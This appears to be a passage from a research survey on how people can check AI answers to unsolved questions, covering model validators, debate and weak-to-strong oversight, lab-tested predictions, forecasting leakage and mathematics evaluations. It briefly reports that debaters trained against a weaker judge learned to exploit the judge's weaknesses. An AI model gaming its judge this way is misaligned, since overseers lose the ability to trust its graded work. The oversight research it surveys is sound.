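Nie and colleagues tested model judges on their 500 unsolved Stack Exchange questions. Their rules about age, views and votes left 33,916 candidates. GPT-4o then tried to answer each question, and o4-mini estimated how likely the answer was to be correct and how likely an expert was to solve the question. They kept a question if the estimated chance that GPT-4o was correct averaged at most 40 per cent, the estimated chance that an expert would solve it averaged at most 70 per cent, and o4-mini judged it clear, solvable in principle and objective in all three runs. This left 7,685 questions, from which human reviewers chose the final 500, often by taking those with the most votes. Of the 500, 395 are scientific or mathematical, and 35 are about science fiction and fantasy.

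The filter may have made the judges' task easier. It probably removed questions where GPT-4o gave a wrong answer that convinced o4-mini, but a model judge most needs practice on wrong answers that convince a model.

### Three checks in a row

The main validator puts each answer through three checks:

1. A model reads the answer, works out what question it seems to address, and compares that with the real question. If someone asks about six points in general position and the answer is about a regular hexagon, this check should catch the mismatch.
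2. The model looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
3. The model judges whether the answer as a whole is accurate and complete.

The model runs each of the three checks three times. An answer moves on only if all three verdicts on a check are favourable, so it needs nine favourable verdicts to pass.

Nie's group measured how well this works on 500 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. Five models from 2025 supplied the answers. These are some of the results:

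| Validator | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple request for a verdict | 22% | 13% | 91% |
| o3, simple request for a verdict | 58% | 21% | 78% |
| Debate among three models | 78% | 25% | 35% |
| o3, three checks | 82% | 31% | 34% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three checks, both must approve | 85% | 40% | 25% |

In a related trial, o3 correctly answered about 20 per cent of the exam questions but correctly judged about 65 per cent of other models' answers. Nie and colleagues take this gap as support for the idea that judging answers is easier than producing them. But the two percentages are hard to compare, because a judge that guessed at random would be right half the time. The rates in the table also imply that only 65 of the 500 answers were correct, so a judge that rejected every answer would have been 87 per cent accurate, better than any validator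 they tried.

Precision is more informative here. Accepting every answer would give a precision of 13 per cent, and Claude's simple verdicts did no better. The best validator reached 40 per cent by passing 40 answers, of which 16 were correct, but it rejected the other 49 correct answers. Making a validator stricter did not always help, as both precision and recall fell when the group extended o3's checks from three rounds to five.

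A judge's raw pass rate can also be very misleading. Claude passed 89 per cent of the answers when only 13 per cent were right. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge's pass rate overstates accuracy when few answers are correct and understates it when nearly all are. For a judge that passes 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, the pass rate is too high when true accuracy is below 75 per cent and too low when it is above. If only 4 per cent of answers are correct, that judge passes 32 per cent of all answers.

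### Judges that favour their own family

When simply asked for a verdict, Gemini overrated its own answers relative to other models' answers, OpenAI's models overrated one another's, and Claude overrated the answers of all models. This may be partly because models from the same company tend to share mistakes. The three-check version of o3 removed most of this bias.

Nie's group also used six validators to rank five models. Four of the five models came first under at least one validator, so the validators' errors affected the order of the models as well as their scores. Only the strongest validator gave the same order as the answer key, and without the key nobody could have known which validator's ranking was right. Choosing the model that answers best as the judge doesn't solve this, since Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more exam questions correctly than o3 but was worse at judging. The group therefore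 warns against ranking models by validators alone.

### What people found among the answers that passed

Nie and colleagues validated answers to the unsolved questions using o3 with three checks, so the precision to compare with is 31 per cent, not the two-model version's 40 per cent. At least one model's answer passed on 144 of the 500 questions. People checked answers to 91 of these questions and found correct ones for 10, or 11 per cent. Counted by answer, 11 of 106 were correct. Many of the wrong answers cited nonexistent references, which the validator missed because it could not search the web.

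The sample doesn't support the conclusion that the validator was about a third as precise on unsolved questions. Nie's group points out that the sample over-represents wrong answers, because they are easier to settle than correct ones. The share with correct answers would be 7 per cent if none of the 53 unchecked questions had one, and 44 per cent if all of them did.

Even if the validator's true precision was 11 per cent, it may not have become worse at judging. It could have passed the same shares of correct and wrong answers as on the exam if about 4 per cent of the submitted answers were correct, compared with 13 per cent on the exam.

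But those shares probably changed. The exam results imply that the validator passed about 11 per cent of wrong answers. On the unsolved questions, it passed 8.8 per cent of all answers from o3, 5 per cent of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, and 1.2 per cent of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These four models had supplied four-fifths of the exam answers, so the validator was stricter on the unsolved questions unless most of the exam passes went to the fifth model, o3-mini. It may have rejected more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. Its recall on the unsolved questions is unknown, because people mostly checked answers that had passed.

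The group did make one small comparison that included rejected answers. Four models each answered 25 of the questions, and the validator and human reviewers gave the same verdict on 98 of the 100 answers. But the reviewers accepted only one of the 100, so agreement mostly meant that both had rejected a bad answer.

Human checking seems to have stalled since then. In June 2026, Stanford University's *About Unsolved Questions* still listed ten solved questions, its latest news was from August 2025, and it included no model released in 2026. GPT-5 had the highest pass rate, with 88 of 500, but no human had confirmed any of its answers. The page does not show how many of those 88 anyone had examined.

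### Judging a solution by what it helps to solve

A model can also be used to assess a solution without being asked for a verdict. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) show a model a hard problem with a proposed solution as a worked example, then ask it a related problem with a known answer. The solution's score is how often the model gets the related problem right. The idea is that a sound method should work on similar problems and a faulty one should not.

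One of the problems comes down to counting objects called left cells in an algebraic structure known as D₈, which has 11,504 of them. One model-written solution correctly reduced the problem to counting left cells, but then counted another kind of object instead and gave the answer 170. The related problem is the same question about a structure called E₇, where a model that copied the faulty method would again count the wrong objects.

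Mathematicians wrote the original problems, and each problem came with four correct and five wrong solutions written by models. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, scored the solutions in this way, the top-scoring solution was correct for 76 per cent of the problems, compared with 67 per cent when the same model judged the solutions directly. Choosing at random would give about 44 per cent. The method also separated right from wrong solutions better than direct judging did on problems the model usually failed to solve.

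The method depends heavily on the choice of related problems. The mathematicians could write ones that were straightforward for anyone who had understood the original because they knew its solution. For an open problem, someone would have to guess which solved problems are close enough. Take the doubling rule for points on a circle. Someone who had never counted the regions for six points could only use circles with up to five as related problems, and the rule would get a perfect score despite failing at six.

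### Knowing that a solution is wrong and knowing where

A judge may reject a flawed solution for a bad reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, tested for this with long solutions in which experts had identified the errors. The subjects included medicine, science, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. The judge first had to decide whether each solution was flawed, and then to describe the error:

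| Flawed solutions | Judge | Rejected | Error correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | o3-mini | 96% | 62% |
| Graduate-level science | GPT-4o | 75% | 41% |
| University mathematics and related subjects | o3-mini | 99% | 75% |
| Medicine | o3-mini | 78% | 66% |
| Medicine | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 54% |
| Medicine | One clinician | 44% | 34% |

The gap between the last two columns was often large. On the science questions, o3-mini also rejected 45 per cent of the correct solutions, so its 96 per cent partly reflects a tendency to reject solutions whether or not they are correct. The clinicians did worse than the best models, although they spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. Recchia's group notes that several clinicians working together might have done better. On Lojban, human experts did much better than every model.

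The hardest task used arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program but gave faulty reasons. Human programmers identified the fault in 26 per cent of these arguments, and the best model did so in 24 per cent. The experts may have disagreed about what the main fault was, so the grading may explain some of the low scores. A judge faces the same kind of problem when a proof of a true theorem contains an extrapolation error, as Lamé's did.

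These models date from early 2025 or before, and another model decided whether each description matched the experts'. Even so, the results are a reason to ask a judge to identify the faulty step as well as give a verdict.

### Two models argue and a weaker judge decides

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise models on questions too hard for the supervisor. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks one. In the circle problem, one model might argue for 32 regions because the earlier counts doubled each time, while the other might argue for 31 and supply a drawing. A judge who couldn't derive the formula could still count the regions in the drawing.

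The debate proposal relies on the claim that refuting a falsehood is easier than defending it. A model arguing for a wrong answer has to defend its whole argument, while its opponent only has to find one fault. If so, rewarding models for winning debates also rewards them for telling the truth.

Recchia and colleagues describe two ways the claim could fail. A false argument may be so long and tangled that the opponent can't find the fault. A model may also know something it can't put into words. For example, it may predict the next word of a document very well without being able to explain its choice, and if a less likely word is easier to defend, debate favours that word. Open questions add a third difficulty, because both models may have learned the same wrong pattern. The model assigned the right answer may then have no good argument for it.

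### Experiments on debate up to 2025

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. Debate helped both human and model judges find the right answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made them less accurate.

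Zachary Kenton and colleagues ran a broader set of tests the same year, including mathematics, programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate generally beat consultancy, but when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, it did not consistently beat the judge answering alone. Debate may have helped in the earlier experiments largely because the debaters quoted the hidden story. Quoting would help little on an open question, where no hidden text contains the answer.

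### Experiments from 2026

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used a simpler form of debate on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges. No model has to defend a position it thinks is wrong. In one pairing, the debater (Gemini 3.1 Pro) could solve 62.5 per cent of the puzzles alone, while the judge (Gemini 3 Flash) could solve 12.5 per cent.

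The judges' score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two. The improvement came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added nothing.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge. Adding the critic also made these judges much less likely to check the solution themselves, and they tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

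In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also tested people, with 507 participants across five experiments. Each participant chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. The title slightly overstates the benefit of debate, because people who read debates started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and ended only slightly above it.

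Groups did better, with weighted voting raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. But discussion could be harmful in panels of similar model judges, where judges in a correct minority gave up their view more often than judges with a wrong view corrected theirs. The opposite happened in more varied panels.

When each model judged alone, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that drop may have been due to chance.

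Cooperation between models may suit the weakest judges better than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Cooperation did 6.3 per cent better than debate with the weakest judge but about 3 per cent worse with stronger ones. However, if both models make the same mistake, they have no disagreement to resolve.

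Developers can also use debates to train models. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. This is another example of overfitting to a grader, and developers have no answer key for detecting it when the question is open.

### Weak supervisors and strong models

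To test whether any of these methods helps people supervise a more capable model, researchers need questions that the supervisors can't answer but experts can. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an arrangement now known as sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between ordinary people's and experts'. For example, people without medical training might use a model to answer questions about surgery, with no help from a doctor. Surgeons then grade the answers. If the group does nearly as well as surgeons would, the method has made up for the group's lack of medical knowledge.

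Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran a basic experiment in 2022 in which people talked to a model while answering exam questions and questions about long stories. People working with the model did better than either the model or people alone. This is encouraging because, to outperform the model, they must have rejected some of its mistakes.

Weak-to-strong training replaces the human supervisor with a model weaker than the one being trained. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones and found that the strong models could outperform their supervisors. This is possible because a strong model may already have the relevant ability from earlier training, and it can learn which task to perform from the weak model's answers without copying every mistake.

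Suppose a weak model is right 60 per cent of the time, and a strong model trained on correct answers is right 90 per cent of the time. If the same strong model reaches 80 per cent when trained on the weak model's answers instead, it has recovered two-thirds of the difference. Calculating any of these figures requires the correct answers. The strong model may also learn the weak model's mistakes if they follow a pattern, such as wrongly applying the doubling rule every time.

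### Whether the evidence carries over to open questions

Apart from the human checks in the UQ project, nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from questions with known answers. A common objection is that relying on the methods for open questions is itself an extrapolation. The judge may have learned to recognise the kinds of error people already know about, and may perform much worse on others.

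Defenders can reply that the participants in a sandwiching experiment don't know the answers either. The surgeons grade the results but don't help, so the participants face the same difficulty as they would if no surgeon knew the answer. If a method works for them, it should also work when no expert knows the answer.

This is a good reply about the judge, but the model's situation also changes. A model that helps people with surgical questions has trained on textbooks that surgeons wrote. It has no such advantage on an open question, where a critic may be no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Elasky's group found that debate did not help under those conditions. They describe debate's usefulness in fields without automatic checks as a hypothesis for further work.

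Researchers can test whether a method still works after smaller changes in the questions. Nie and colleagues took validators they had tried on *Humanity's Last Exam*, applied them unchanged to 30 Stack Exchange questions with accepted answers, and found a similar pattern of results. This makes it less likely that the validators work only on exam questions, but people had already answered the questions in both sets.

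Mathematical guarantees have a similar limitation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* derives guarantees for a person who questions a model over several rounds, but they depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Anyone applying the guarantees has to supply upper bounds on both rates. To trust the first bound on an open question, they would need a reason that doesn't come only from questions with known answers.

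The objection has less force when a critic finds a specific fault. If a model reports a false step on page seven of the Goldbach argument, a mathematician can check that step. Even a critic that raises nine false alarms for every real error may be worth using if each alarm takes only a few minutes to check. But if the critic reports no errors, the mathematician has no particular step to check and can only judge the report by how often the critic has missed errors in other proofs.

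## Experiments and forecasts as checks

People can test some claims without reading the argument for them. For example, if a model predicts that a compound will lose its electrical resistance when cooled, a laboratory can make the compound, cool it and measure the resistance. The measurement provides an answer that no expert had, whether or not the model's reasoning was sound.

### What makes a test fair

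Suppose a model proposes 500 such compounds and its developer announces that three of them worked. This is good evidence of the model's ability only if the test meets four conditions:

- The developer fixed the predictions beforehand. If the model had predicted only "unusual electrical properties", almost any measurement could count as a success.
- The outcome was not available to the model. Another laboratory may already have made one of the compounds and described it in a thesis that is in the training data.
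- The developer counts the failures. Three successes out of 500 is a rate of 0.6 per cent.
- The model beats a baseline. If chemists who pick similar compounds at random also succeed three times in 500, the model has added nothing.

Failures need some care too, because an impure sample can hide a property that the pure compound has.

A protein design test from August 2026 comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Two Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 target proteins, and laboratory tests showed which designs worked. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20 per cent of the designs were hits, with rates ranging from zero to 90 per cent depending on the target. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports hits on 14 of the 15 targets. Both figures can be right, but a reader who sees only the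 second might not realise that most of the designs failed.

Anthropic chose mainly well-studied targets so that it could compare its results with published hit rates, but the models may have read about proteins that bind to those targets. It added two new targets, which reduce this problem but have fewer published results to compare with.

### Grading the statements in an AI system's reports

Whether a protein binds is a single yes-or-no question, but a research report contains many claims of different kinds. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) describes a system from Edison Scientific that works for up to 12 hours on a given dataset and research goal. The system analyses the data, reads about 1,500 papers and writes reports in which every statement cites a publication or code.

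To measure Kosmos's accuracy, the group took 102 statements from three reports and had scientists mark each one as supported or refuted. The scientists did their own analysis or searched the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. If a scientist was unsure because a statement was unclear, the group clarified it and asked for a definite verdict.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Count that fits the percentage |
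|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The sample has only 19 synthesis statements, so the true accuracy for that type could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 77 per cent. But if all three types were equally accurate, a result this low for synthesis would occur in fewer than 2 per cent of samples, so the drop is probably real.

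Extrapolation errors could cause such a drop. In one run, Kosmos had to explain why cooling protects the brains of mice from injury. It found more of certain building blocks of RNA in the cold brains and concluded that the cells were recycling old material rather than making more from scratch. This may have been right, but the data showed only how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast the cells were making it. Mitchener and colleagues point out that ruling out new production would require measurements over time.

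Mitchener and colleagues suggest a different cause, Kosmos's tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. The scientists also noticed that it makes claims that are too strong.

The drop could occur without any new kind of mistake. If a synthesis statement depends on two data analyses and one claim from the literature, and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.855 × 0.855 × 0.821). To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to work out what went wrong in each refuted synthesis statement, and there are only about eight.

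The group didn't grade statements from human-written reports in the same way, so the 79.4 per cent accuracy rate has no human baseline. It does give users an idea of how much checking they face. At that rate, 15 to 20 of the 75 to 100 claims in an average Kosmos report would be wrong, and the user wouldn't know which ones.

Replication can catch some of these errors. In another run, Kosmos studied how ageing affects mouse neurons in a brain region that Alzheimer's disease attacks early. It found that the genes that keep a certain fat molecule on the inside of the cell's outer membrane become less active in these neurons. When the molecule is on the outside, it signals the brain's immune cells to eat the neuron, so Kosmos proposed that immune cells eat these neurons as the mice age. Another research group's data showed a smaller decline in the same genes' activity, and data from people with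 Alzheimer's showed a similar trend.

This makes it less likely that Kosmos had overfitted to one dataset. But neither comparison tested whether immune cells remove neurons for this reason, so the proposed mechanism could still be an extrapolation error.

### Agents that did the engineering but not the research

Kosmos starts with a dataset that someone has chosen and prepared. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents more freedom in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central question of an unpublished paper, had an agent investigate it, and asked the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't find the paper's answer on the web, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

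They argue that this is a better test than sending machine-written papers to anonymous reviewers. A developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Luck also affects which papers are accepted. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one on the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other on detecting distribution shift in models that predict from tabular data. For each paper's question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and a separate budget for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, fixed most of the technical faults and wrote complete papers. The researchers had to fix one bug in the surrounding software, and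 later asked for clearer writing.

The original authors gave the persona paper a 2 and the other paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The worst fault in the paper on distribution shift was an extrapolation error. The agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proving a general claim by example. The agent had dropped all six of its approaches within the first 14 hours and tried no others, although it had more than 100 hours left.

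The persona paper had different problems. The agent had picked the personality traits by hand, and one of its measures may have been circular. The agent had also planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

The agents could also have a copy of the model review their drafts, and its reviews included many of the same objections. One was that six failed statistics don't show that every other one would fail. The agents needed better experiments, but they mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, but since both papers were bad, we can't tell whether it would accept a good one.

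Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. To check whether the software or the model caused the poor results, they repeated the distribution-shift project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. That agent found a more realistic dataset but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. The group plans to test more papers and stronger models.

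### An enzyme system that someone had already studied

Choosing unpublished work hides the answer from a model only if nobody has shared that work with it. This is hard to guarantee because many scientists now use models to edit their drafts.

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and chose 20 for a closer look. An agent noticed a series of repeated DNA sequences next to one of these genes, in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats resembled part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system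 that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool.

Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that bacteria produced small RNA molecules when researchers gave them the repeats, but the researchers have not shown that the enzyme is active or what the system does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding preliminary but said it might be a new gene-editing mechanism. That suggestion is an extrapolation from a resemblance, and further experiments can test it.

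A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The group had not published the work but had shared it with Claude, including drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports that both groups had used the same data from a 2022 experiment to identify the RNA molecules. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

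There are several possible explanations:

- Claude learned about the system from Mestre's drafts. He told elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* that he had no proof of this.
- Anthropic's scientists already knew about the system and guided the agents towards it. Mestre considers this more likely. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer quoted in The Irish Times, said that many people in the field know about these systems.
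- Public sources provided part of the answer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, although Anthropic says that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and a second protein as parts of the system.
- The agents found the repeats independently. Mestre himself accepts that coincidences happen when people in a field do similar work.

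Anthropic's report did not include the exact prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the agents received. Publishing the prompts and the agents' logs would help outsiders judge this. Someone could also give the same task to a model that had never received Mestre's drafts. If that model also found the repeats, the drafts were not necessary for the discovery.

Whichever explanation is right, anyone can look for the repeats in the viruses' DNA, and a laboratory can test what the repeats do. The dispute matters more when the discovery is used as evidence of how Claude performs on other open questions. If the answer was in the training data or the instructions, the discovery is an example of contamination. If the agents found the system independently, it is one success, and calculating a success rate would also require results for the other 19 shortlisted genes.

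### How to score a forecast

Nobody can have shared a draft containing the result of next year's election, so forecasting provides the clearest examples of questions that nobody can yet answer. Repeated forecasts also build the kind of track record that Goldman recommends to outsiders.

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. For example, before sharing any results, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators how likely the agents were to produce a paper that earned at least a weak acceptance. The median answer was 30 per cent. Neither paper was accepted, so that forecast scores 0.3², or 0.09, while a forecast of 90 per cent would have scored 0.81.

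The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. If someone believes an event has a 30 per cent chance and says so, their expected score is 0.21. If they say zero to sound more certain, their expected score rises to 0.30.

Average scores can hide important differences. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test with 50 questions that are like coin tosses and 50 about rare events with a 5 per cent chance, where lower scores are better. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but only guesses on the coin tosses, and averages 0.125. Another has no insight into the rare events but does somewhat better than guessing on the coin tosses, and wins with an average of about 0.10, even though people may care much more about the rare events.

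### Models against expert forecasters

In 2024 several research groups suggested that language models could forecast about as well as people. Paleka and colleagues are skeptical of these comparisons because many of the questions came from forecasting websites where people had already posted their predictions. A model that finds those predictions can match the human forecasters by copying them. Paleka and colleagues propose measuring how much a model improves on the human forecasts, in which case the model can be allowed to see them.

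ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids many problems by asking about events that haven't happened yet. In October 2025, the institute reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. It projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026, so the gap may have narrowed or closed since. But the comparison covers a limited range of subjects. About half of ForecastBench's original 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts, and many questions followed a few fixed templates.

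### When the outcome leaks into the test

Forecasts can take months or years to check, so researchers often test models on past events and try to withhold anything published afterwards. Paleka and colleagues found that the outcome can still leak to the model in several ways.

When a forecasting test includes only questions whose answers are already known, a model can sometimes infer an answer from the date of the test. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A researcher building a test in 2025 might include that question because the answer was known by then. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" by 2025. A model that knows when the test is taking place can therefore infer that the answer is "no" without knowing anything about her health. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published test,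 and at least 10 per cent in another, had outcomes that could be inferred from the test date.

Questions written from news reports have a similar problem, because journalists mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether a body would be found in a rubbish bin on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask this beforehand. Even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80 per cent of the yes/no questions in the collection it came from.

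Search engines leak information too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, the first result was misdated and contained later information. The second was an article about how the United States elects its president. It probably ranked so highly because of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, so a modern search engine's choice of old articles can reveal later events.

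A model's official knowledge cutoff is not a reliable safeguard either. GPT-4o's was October 2023, but when the researchers told it that its knowledge extended to November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. They can't be certain that this was a leak, because newspapers had already discussed a possible meeting in October, and the model might have guessed the date.

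Even with no leaks, a set of related questions can reward gambling. Suppose a test has 100 questions that all depend on which of two equally likely candidates wins an election. An honest forecaster answers 50 per cent to all of them and scores 0.25. Five other forecasters answer as if one candidate is certain to win, and another five as if the other is. Five of these ten will score a perfect 0 and take the top places, although they knew no more than the honest forecaster, and the rest will score 1. Testing forecasters over several separate periods would make this strategy less likely to succeed.

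Paleka and colleagues argue that these problems make good scores hard to trust, but they don't prove that any published score was too high as a result. Researchers can avoid most of the leaks by recording predictions before the events, although they then have to wait for the outcomes.

### Untested candidates and distant dates

Experiments are expensive, so laboratories usually test only the most promising candidates. If a model ranks 1,000 compounds and 12 of the top 20 work, its precision on those 20 is 60 per cent. Its recall is unknown because the laboratory hasn't tested the other 980. The laboratory could test 20 of those at random, but even if all 20 failed, as many as 136 of the 980 might still work (the 95 per cent upper confidence limit).

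Forecasting is a limited check because questions take time to resolve. A developer who wants to score a model's forecasts this year has to use questions that will resolve this year, and the model may do well on those by following a pattern that later stops holding.

For example, suppose a flask starts with 1,000 bacteria, whose number at first doubles every day. Growth slows as food runs short, and the population levels off at one million. A model that simply keeps doubling the number would make these predictions:

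| Day | Predicted bacteria (thousands) | Actual bacteria (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

The model's predictions are within about 3 per cent of the truth for the first five days, but by day 15 its prediction is 34 times too high. Someone who had tested it only on the first five days would have had no reason to expect this error unless they knew about the food.

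People who need a long-range forecast can ask the same model for predictions about earlier dates. If a model forecasts sea levels for 2060, it can also forecast them for 2030. A large error in 2030 would be a good reason to distrust the 2060 forecast. An accurate 2030 forecast would be mildly encouraging, but it would cover only four of the 34 years between 2026 and 2060.

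## Evaluations that measure errors where answers are missing

Experiments and forecasts can show whether a particular answer was right. Measuring how often a model is wrong also requires counting the answers that nobody announces.

Between May and September 2026, language models disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (about when polynomial maps can be reversed) and produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Mathematicians can check each of these results, but we can't tell from them how often the same models failed, because three successes could come from five attempts or from 5,000.

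Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, points out that most of the evidence about AI in mathematics does not come from controlled tests. He names four shortcomings:

- Reporting bias. People announce successes and keep quiet about failures.
- Undisclosed cost. They often don't say how many attempts they made or how much computing they used.
- Human help. A mathematician may have steered the model towards the answer.
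- Contamination. Some of the solution may already have been in the literature.

Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth, that different models rarely attempt the same problems under the same conditions. Without such comparisons, nobody can tell which models are better or when models could first solve a given problem.

Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, used a model to go through 32,944 mathematics preprints from March to August 2026 and found 1,712 whose authors disclosed a substantive contribution by AI. Those preprints discuss 717 named open problems, and their authors describe 510 of the problems (71 per cent) as fully resolved. This percentage is subject to reporting bias, because mathematicians whose models make no progress usually have nothing to post, so it doesn't measure how often models solve the open problems people give them. Jin, Ke and Sui also relied on the preprint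 authors' claims that the solutions were correct.

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October address 372 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, so about 9 per cent of them have a claimed result. This is not a success rate, because many of the results were unverified.

Researchers can avoid reporting bias by choosing the problems before anyone knows which ones a model will solve. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT models on 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers, with up to three attempts at each. The models produced purported counterexamples to 70 conjectures and purported proofs of 55, and a model acting as reviewer accepted 84 per cent of these 125 results.

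No expert checked them, however, and some of the counterexamples rely on loose wording. One model used a graph with a single point to refute a conjecture about graphs, and labeled it a "literal counterexample". As in the Aletheia study, a claim that passes a model's review may still be wrong or answer a different question from the one intended.

Fuller records would help with the other shortcomings. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluations to take account of the exact problem statement, the model's settings, the computing used, every human intervention and the history of reviews. But records of one success don't reveal which other attempts failed. To capture those failures, evaluators have to choose the problems and set the rules in advance.

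### Problems with unpublished solutions

The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so experts know the answers but the models were not trained on them. In February 2026, the organisers put the first batch of ten problems online and gave everyone a week to solve them. Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that models collectively solved at least six, but that some solutions were almost impossible to check and it was hard to tell how much people had helped. OpenAI's results partly reflect human judgement, because for some problems people chose the best of a few attempts for the company to present, according to its *First Proof submissions*.

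The organisers therefore ran the second batch themselves, under rules described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Each of the ten problems had a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. The contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI system unless the provider kept no data. The organisers tried the candidate problems on several models and dropped two whose solutions followed quickly from the literature. None of those models solved any of the remaining ten.

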